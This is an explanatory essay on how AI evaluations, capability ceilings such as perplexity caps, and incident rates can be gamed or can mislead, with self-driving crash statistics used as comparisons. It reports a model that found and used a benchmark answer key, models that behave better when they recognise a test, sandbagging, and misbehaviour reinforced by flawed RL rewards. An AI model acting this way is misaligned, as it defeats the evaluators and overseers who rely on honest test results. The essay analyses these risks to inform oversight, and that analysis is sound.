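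Intent to game a benchmark is hard to prove. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and the public learned of this only after OpenAI had advertised its o3 model's results on it. According to Branford and Kraft, only a verbal agreement stopped OpenAI from training on the problems. OpenAI therefore had an opportunity to game the benchmark, but that isn't evidence that it did. There is better evidence about Meta's Llama 4 models. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

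### Reporting the best of many attempts

In 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but the version Meta released to the public gave shorter and plainer answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labeled the ranked version experimental, but many users assumed the two were the same model.

Singh and colleagues identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately on the website before the Llama 4 release. The website published scores only for models that became public, so a developer could test many versions and release the one that scored best.

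This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some luck, and the highest of several scores usually has good luck in it:

$$E[\max(\hat{\beta}_1, \dots, \hat{\beta}_N)] > E[\hat{\beta}_k]$$

where $\hat{\beta}_k$ is the measured score of version $k$. A safety test with a pass mark of 90% would have the same weakness. If a company tests 27 models on separate samples, and each has only the 3% chance of passing that the 88% model had under the Chinese standard, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass.

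To test how much luck matters, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is true, but the noise is also why submitting several copies helps, since the developer can keep the highest score.

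The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage. The paper's simulations are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Arena says these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as people keep voting. Neither side is neutral. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena's leaderboard.

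New votes remove the effect of luck, as Arena says, but not the advantage of a version that happens to suit Arena's voters, for example because it writes long, cheerful answers. Arena considers it good that developers can find their best model this way, and it is good if the voters want what other users want.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score that includes votes from before a model's release counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A developer that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers can still test several versions in private and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish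 every private score and to set a public limit on the number of versions, such as three at a time, but the policy does neither.

### Models that recognize a test

A model can also distort its own score. In March 2026 Anthropic described a case from its testing of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions. The model inferred from the unusual form of the questions that it was taking a test, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, point out that the model looked up the answers during the test, so this wasn't contamination. It also wasn't gaming by the developer, which published the incident itself.

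A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. Current models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

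It is harder to know how often models suspect, unprompted, that they are being tested. Some write this suspicion in their reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's evaluations. Researchers can also look for signs of suspicion in a model's internal activity, which are more common. In one Anthropic study, these signs appeared in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

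*Evaluation Awareness* is a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report Anthropic published with the model. The notes report that internal signs of suspicion appeared in 6.8% of the model's turns in simulated conversations, while the model mentioned a suspicion in only 1.1%. Someone who read only what the model wrote would have missed most of these signs.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, found that models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers added such reasoning, which is good evidence of a causal effect. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those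 where it didn't. However, the tasks that looked like tests may have differed in other ways, and the study found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one case, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation and should perhaps refuse, but it carried out the instruction.

Some of the disagreement may come from the term "evaluation awareness." *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A model that can identify a test when asked may never do so unprompted.

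Vishwarupe and colleagues define the quantity that a regulator would want to know. If $P_T$ is how often a model does something in a test and $P_D$ is how often it does the same thing in real use, the gap is

$$\text{ED} = P_T - P_D$$

In a hypothetical example, a model schemes against its users in 5% of test cases and the limit is 10%, so it appears to pass. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate outside tests is 25%.

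An average safety score provably can't reveal whether a model is less safe when a conversation looks like ordinary use than when it looks like a test, however many questions the score covers. Suppose half the conversations in an evaluation look like tests and half look like ordinary use. One model is always safe in the first half and never in the second, while another is safe half the time in both. Each model scores 50%, so the evaluator has to score the two halves separately to see the difference.

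### How this differs from a defeat device

Nothing in these studies suggests that AI developers set out to teach their models to recognize tests, whereas Volkswagen cheated with its diesels on purpose and in secret. Newer models tend to be better at recognizing tests, as they are at most things, and much of the evidence comes from the developers. In 2025 Anthropic didn't report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a group of tests involving blackmail and attempted murder, because the model had often noticed that the scenarios were tests. Anthropic wrote that it did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable everywhere.

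The gap can also go in either direction. Carmakers that prepared a car for the test almost always wanted lower emissions, except when they were setting a baseline. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave worse than usual because its actions there have no real consequences, or it may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

Finally, regulators can check a car's laboratory result against its fuel meter, but chatbots have no equivalent. Even if someone counted the unsafe answers in real conversations, a low count wouldn't show that the test result was right, because most people ask about harmless things. The comparison works only if the model faces the same task in both settings, which isn't possible for some tests. Anthropic's blackmail scenario, for example, may have no counterpart in ordinary use.

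## Can a ceiling on an average capability score be enforced?

When a rule sets a maximum test score instead of a minimum, the developer benefits if its model does worse rather than better. Magic set a minor ceiling of this kind when it promised to expand its safety policy once a model passed 50% on LiveCodeBench. OpenAI and Anthropic are now arguing about a much more important one.

A ceiling is harder to check than a floor. A model that solves 70% of a set of problems without having seen the answers can solve at least that many. A model that solves 40% may be unable to do better, or its developer may have given it too little time or trained it to fail.

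Averaging makes this worse, because a model's weaknesses can offset a dangerous strength. Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that averages more than 60 on ten tests, one of which measures hacking. The rule would block a model that scores 62 on every test but allow one that scores 95 on hacking and 55 on the other nine, because its average is 59.

A company that lowers its score by making its product worse loses sales, which discourages this kind of evasion. A ceiling is therefore easiest to evade when it applies to something customers never notice.

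### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its training has two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it practices tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

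$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens of a text. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223. Their average, 0.768, is the loss, and the perplexity is 2.15. The model's average uncertainty was therefore about equivalent to a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Stronger models have lower losses, so a ceiling on capability becomes a minimum for loss.

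Loss is itself an average, and one bad guess can raise it without limit. If the model had given the third token a probability of one in a million instead of 0.8, the loss would have been 5.3 and the perplexity 200. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate, because perplexity also depends on the model's confidence.

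### Why OpenAI's chief scientist wants common limits

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that modern AI's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that later techniques mostly harness it. The post gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that the models hadn't trained on.

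杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that GPT-3.5, which scored about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and that GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, models made major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

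*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, which is for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements." Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be, and the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not a proposed cap.

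Models could reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is at 0.761. If the recent rate continues, released models will reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six. An unreleased OpenAI model was already at 0.732 in November.

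Loss is useful as a warning sign because it reflects a wide range of abilities in one number and developers can measure it before RL begins. It stays useful as models improve, whereas many benchmarks become useless once models can answer every question. It may also help developers notice abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Du et al. (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold. Models of different sizes with the same loss also performed equally well. But these models all had the same architecture, training data and tokenizer, unlike models from competing companies.

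*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledges, then adds others. Companies' figures are hard to compare, loss is a poor guide to performance on particular tasks, it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Loss can't reach zero because some parts of a text are unpredictable. As it approaches its unknown minimum, a small drop could bring a large gain in ability, so nobody knows how much more dangerous a model with a loss of 0.70 would be than one with a loss of 0.75.

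### GPT-4.5 and o3

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool," useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss misses what a model learns from RL. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the figures behind this argument. The losses are OpenAI's, and the scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The last column applies an invented limit of 0.88:

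| Model | Loss | Capability score | Allowed if loss must stay above 0.88? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |

The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

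The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph. Pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining.

Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity might slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. The method was to fit the equation

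$$\text{capability score} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

where $c$ is how fast scores rise among models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%.

On these figures, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that this could still be worth doing. But the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. A cap would also give every developer a reason to put more money and talent into later training, which would make the slowdown smaller than estimated.

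### A worse number at almost no cost

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could make loss look worse without weakening the finished model. As 机器之心 explains, several ordinary choices about how to train or measure a model can have this effect, so a company wouldn't need to lie. Customers don't use the raw pretrained model or pay for a low loss, so the trick would hurt sales about as little as taping over the seams of a test car.

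People disagree somewhat about how serious this is. Larsen and colleagues agree that developers can game perplexity, but think it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is a concrete measurement. Davidmanheim also thinks most alternatives would be easier to game, although a company could trivially sabotage its result on a known dataset.

An outside evaluator could measure the loss on secret text, which would stop the simplest forms of sabotage. The evaluator could also look for models that are much more capable than you would expect from their loss. But o3 fits that description, and its developer had no cap to evade. To tell a manipulated loss from successful RL, the evaluator would have to see how the company trained the model. According to 机器之心, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to employees'.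 That access would make such checks more realistic.

### The same text in six tokens or nine

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total probability of one in a thousand, so the negative logarithm is 6.91 for both. One model divides the sentence into six tokens and the other into nine:

$$\frac{6.91}{6} = 1.15 \qquad\qquad \frac{6.91}{9} = 0.77$$

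Two models can predict a sentence equally well, but the one that splits it into more tokens will have a lower loss per token and can appear much stronger. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so under a limit on loss per token, its models would look closer to the limit than they are.

Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam replied in its defense that the proposal wasn't a specific rule and that the adjustment wouldn't be hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, since a regulator could divide by the number of characters instead. Ivanov used a measure that doesn't depend on how a model divides text. Davidmanheim still objects that a company proposing a common rule shouldn't leave its competitors to explain how to make it fair.

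Changing the denominator doesn't solve the whole problem, because some texts are easier to predict than others. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) says that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1, its model from March 2023, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. If these numbers were comparable with OpenAI's, Claude 1 would already have been far beyond the range that worries Pachocki. A common limit would need a common set of texts, which an outside body would have to keep secret and replace as models learned from newer data.

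### Moving the effort to reinforcement learning

Third, a cap on pretraining could push companies toward a riskier kind of training. They could put a smaller pretrained model through much more RL. They could also move some text prediction into the RL stage, which would make it less clear what the rule covers.

Kaplan argues that heavy RL is more likely to make a model misbehave. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. If one rewards the wrong behavior, more training can strengthen it. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes some recent incidents partly to flawed environments.

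Anthropic also compared four models from the same round of later training in an automated audit, where a lower score means less misbehavior. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. So the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. This is weak evidence for the claim about RL, because the comparison is between amounts of pretraining and includes only four models. Fable 5.2 was the best at recognizing that it was being tested, as 机器之心 notes, so its low score may partly reflect that.

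Further pretraining also carries a risk. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI models that do the monitoring to improve too. Capping pretraining alone would reduce one risk and probably increase the other, so the case for it depends on which risk is larger, and that isn't obvious.

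The move to RL resembles carmakers' move from cars to light trucks, since both respond to a rule that is stricter in one category than in another. But light trucks still had a fuel economy standard, whereas a limit on loss alone would leave RL unlimited. A vehicle is also either a car or a truck, while an AI model goes through both pretraining and RL, so a developer could pretrain up to the limit and then add as much RL as it liked. Finally, a crossover that regulators reclassify as a truck burns the same amount of fuel as before, but more RL makes a model more capable, which the limit was meant to prevent.

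### Indices that combine many benchmarks

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a measure of what the finished model can do, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates the index from 59 benchmarks and publishes scores for 264 models. It first converts every benchmark to a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 1 (a perfect score). On a test with four choices per question, guessing gets 25%, so a model that answers 70% correctly receives (70 − 25) / 75, or 0.6. Epoch AI also corrects for known errors in a benchmark and leaves out models with fewer than four results.

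The index isn't a simple average. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a technique for placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its usual form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 0.5. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, so it can compare two models even if they took different tests.

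Such an index has two advantages over loss as a basis for a ceiling. It includes the effects of RL, and a developer would usually have to make its product worse, or lie about it, to get a lower score. Epoch AI also takes each model's best result across different settings, which suits a ceiling meant to limit how much a model can do.

But the index still combines different kinds of skills. Its 59 benchmarks include two that test hacking, ExploitBench and Cybench, alongside chess puzzles and creative writing. A model that was unusually good at hacking and mediocre at everything else would have a mediocre overall score. The choice of which questions to include would also affect this score, as it does a safety score.

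How models are tested can also determine which ones exceed a ceiling. On Anthropic's version of the index, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, so a ceiling of 178 would block only Fable 5.2. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the publicly available one, so part of the 3-point gap may come from the difference in setups.

Regulators could use a combined index differently under the EU's AI Act, to compare a model with the most advanced ones. The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can consider a model's benchmark results, its autonomy and its number of users. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a company could stay below it for years while its own models became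 much more capable, as long as the leading models improved as quickly.

### Staying just below the line

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A developer can sandbag by putting little effort into testing, or by training its model to fail questions that look like a known test. A model could also sandbag without anyone intending it, if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. An evaluator can respond by giving the model good tools, several attempts and some extra training on similar tasks. If a little training raises the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already.

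A developer that can repeat a test can also benefit from luck by reporting only its lowest score, just as a developer facing a floor can report only its highest. A regulator can guard against this by counting every attempt, or by setting the limit a few points below the level it is worried about.

Economists could detect carmakers' response to Japan's weight-based targets because an unusually large number of cars weighed just enough to qualify for an easier target. The same method would work poorly for advanced AI, because a handful of companies release only a few such models each year. A model just under the limit might be there by design or by coincidence.

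Models can also fall below a threshold without any attempt to evade it, as already happens with thresholds for computing power. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ computing operations to define a frontier model. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, many of them far less, even though some were among the most capable in the world. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. That would cover more of today's models, but better algorithms will keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

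## What can an aggregate incident rate hide?

Suppose people use an AI system for 10 million risky sessions a year, in which it gives advice about medication or can delete files, and 100 of those sessions end in harm, a rate of 10 incidents per million sessions. Its developer then builds the same system into a phone keyboard, where it corrects spelling in another 90 million sessions a year and harms nobody. The rate falls to 1 per million, although there are still 100 incidents a year and asking the system about medication is as risky as before.

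An aggregate incident rate is an average weighted by use. If $w_i$ is the share of sessions of type $i$ and $r_i$ is the incident rate for that type, then

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

A company can lower the overall rate by making some type of session safer or by changing the mix of sessions. If it had to meet a ceiling of 5 per million, it could prevent 50 of the 100 incidents or add 10 million harmless sessions. It could also count messages instead of sessions, which would cut the rate by 90% if sessions average ten messages.

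Adding a spelling tool isn't gaming if customers want one, and 1 per million is the right figure for someone who wants to know how often the whole product does harm. But a patient who is about to ask about a dose needs the rate for questions like that.

Automated driving is the best-measured example, because American companies have to report their crashes and people have driven the same streets for decades.

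### Autopilot's easier miles

In 2018, Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Until early 2021, Teslas on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas driven manually with only safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on.

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, asked how much of that difference came from the roads. In a study that tracked a small number of cars, mostly Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of the miles people drove themselves. In a large study of ordinary drivers, cars crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

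These figures are enough for a rough check. Set the freeway crash rate at 1 and assume that Autopilot makes no difference to safety:

$$\text{Autopilot: } 0.93 \times 1 + 0.07 \times 2.01 = 1.07 \qquad \text{manual: } 0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 2.01 = 1.71$$

Autopilot's crash rate would be 37% lower just because of where people use it. When Goodall adjusted for road type, the 43% advantage shrank to 10%. The adjustment is approximate because it uses the freeway ratio from other cars and infers road type from the speed limit, so the true advantage could easily be a little larger or zero. Goodall also estimated that adjusting for the ages of Tesla owners would raise the company's reported crash rates by 11%. He couldn't compare those rates directly with the general public's because Tesla hadn't defined clearly enough how severe a crash had to be to count.

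Tesla later changed the comparison group. It had originally reported separate rates for manual driving with and without its active safety features. In January 2023 it merged the two and revised its past figures. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, compared the old and new numbers for the same 11 quarters:

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Average |
|---|---|
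| Manual driving with active safety features (old) | 48.7 |
| Manual driving without them (old) | 69.7 |
| All manual driving (revised) | 71.3 |

A weighted average can't be higher than both of the numbers it combines, so Tesla must have changed more than the categories. The company said it had also removed double-counted crashes, invalid mileage records and events in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed. But the merged rate should still be close to 48.7, because most drivers apparently leave the safety features on. Tesla's automatic emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive, and a survey of cars at service departments found that 93% of front crash prevention systems were switched on.

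The revision hardly changed Autopilot's crash rate, but Autopilot's advantage over the comparison group grew from 43% to 62%, based on simple averages of the quarterly rates. Goodall considered several explanations and couldn't confirm any from the published data. There is no evidence that Tesla revised the figures to make Autopilot look better, but a reader who had only the new figures would see a much larger advantage than the old ones showed.

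Regulators can get the mileage wrong too. In 2017 NHTSA announced that Tesla's rate of crashes in which airbags deployed had dropped by almost 40% after the company added Autosteer, part of Autopilot. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim*, a replication using data obtained through a lawsuit, found problems in the mileage records and concluded that the claim was not well founded.

### Waymo and human drivers

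Waymo's robotaxis operate without a human driver. A peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), compared their crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers, separately for 11 types of crash. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to more than 220 million miles, through March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury (Waymo, 2026). The first figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 50 that human drivers would have had.

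Where a fleet drives can greatly change its crash rate, so comparisons need to match the areas. On Waymo's estimates, human drivers have 2.03 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 7.25 in San Francisco. A fleet of average human drivers that split its miles evenly between the two cities would have a rate of 4.64. If it moved to 80% Phoenix and 20% San Francisco, the rate would fall by 34%, to 3.07, with no change in the driving. Waymo therefore uses human crash data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Risk adjustment for surgeons has the same purpose.

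Separating types of crash shows where the remaining problems are. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |

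Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. Usually another vehicle rear-ends the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

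Teoh and colleagues found 64 driverless Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough that someone might have called the police. Overall, that is 1.28 per million miles, or 68% below the human rate. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but it had only two such crashes there.

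The human benchmark is less settled than these percentages suggest. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculated that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of 7.25 for human drivers. The two estimates cover different periods, and Waymo's includes an estimate of crashes not reported to the police. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives extra weight to the busy streets where it gets most of its business. Both methods show a large reduction in injury crashes, 76% with one and 90% with the other, but a regulator setting a numerical limit would still have to choose between two very different benchmarks for the same city.

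Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, and the human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Beating that average improves public safety, but a careful driver might be safer still.

The result also doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. In San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while its rival Cruise crashed considerably more often. A single rate for all driverless cars would have improved as Waymo's share of the miles grew, even if Cruise's cars got no safer.

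### Which crashes count

A rate also depends on which incidents are counted. When NHTSA began requiring crash reports in 2021, companies had to report almost any physical contact. In June 2025 the agency introduced minimum levels of property damage for reporting, closer to those that apply when human drivers report crashes to the police.

That change could remove most of the reports. Teoh and colleagues read 736 crash descriptions from before the change and judged 78% too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. Waymo says 41% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Suppose a company has 100 crashes in 10 million miles and no longer has to report 78 of them. Its official rate falls from 10 to 2.2 per million miles, even though its cars drive exactly as before. The new threshold is probably the better one, because a regulator learns little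 about safety from scratches. But anyone who compares counts from 2024 and 2026 has to apply the same definition to both years.

Measures of severity can mislead as well. A tow is one common sign of a serious crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in the federal data in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage doesn't explain the imbalance, because automated cars are usually the ones that get hit, often while standing still. Operators tow a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if only a sensor is broken. When Jang counted every tow, backing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers, but no backing crash qualified as serious when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

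Injuries are a more natural measure, but they depend on how many people are in the car. About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. In Jang's comparison, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, 44% of crashes injured someone, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference.

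A robotaxi driving empty to a customer adds miles with fewer people at risk, like the spelling session in the opening example. But those miles are real driving, and a crash that injures nobody is better than one that injures a passenger. That benefit would shrink if empty robotaxis added a lot of traffic.

Even a perfectly accurate injury rate gives a bruise and a death the same weight. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations that October. A crash rate counts this as one crash, the same as a minor collision. Conditional value at risk, which averages just the worst cases, would help only if someone had first rated the severity of each case.

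### Thirty million hours without a death

For the worst outcomes, the usual difficulty is that nothing has happened yet. Suppose each of $n$ independent trials has a probability $p$ of causing harm. The chance of seeing no harm at all is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest $p$ that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

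A thousand safe answers in a row therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To support a claim that its vehicles meet the EU's indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. The fleet of 10,000 vehicles in the earlier example would take a year to drive that many hours. If one person died during that time, the manufacturer would need about 47 million hours in total to support the same claim.

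Goodall cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock that 100 vehicles would have to drive nonstop for 12.5 years to show that their rate of fatal crashes is no worse than the national average. The software would change many times over those years, and after each major update it would be unclear how many of the earlier hours still count.

Chatbots answer billions of questions, so AI companies have more trials to work with and more opportunities for rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million requests and receives a million requests a day, it will give one harmful answer a day on average.

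### Measuring a failure that almost never happens

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply with it on another try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models that developers had trained to refuse them, 10,000 times each. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer for four of the models. For the single answer, the model always chose its most likely next word:

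| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama, Qwen and Phi-4 look about equally safe when judged by single answers, but after 10,000 tries, the share for Llama is almost three times as high as for Phi-4.

Asking everything 10,000 times is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, collected answers from that version, and corrected for how much more likely it was to give them. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the probability for the unsafe version, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

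$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\, h(x_j)$$

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it half the time. In 500 tries, the original model would probably never give it, while the unsafe version would give it about 250 times. We weight each of those answers by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. The weights add up to about 1/20, and dividing by 500 tries gives about 1/10,000, the original model's rate.

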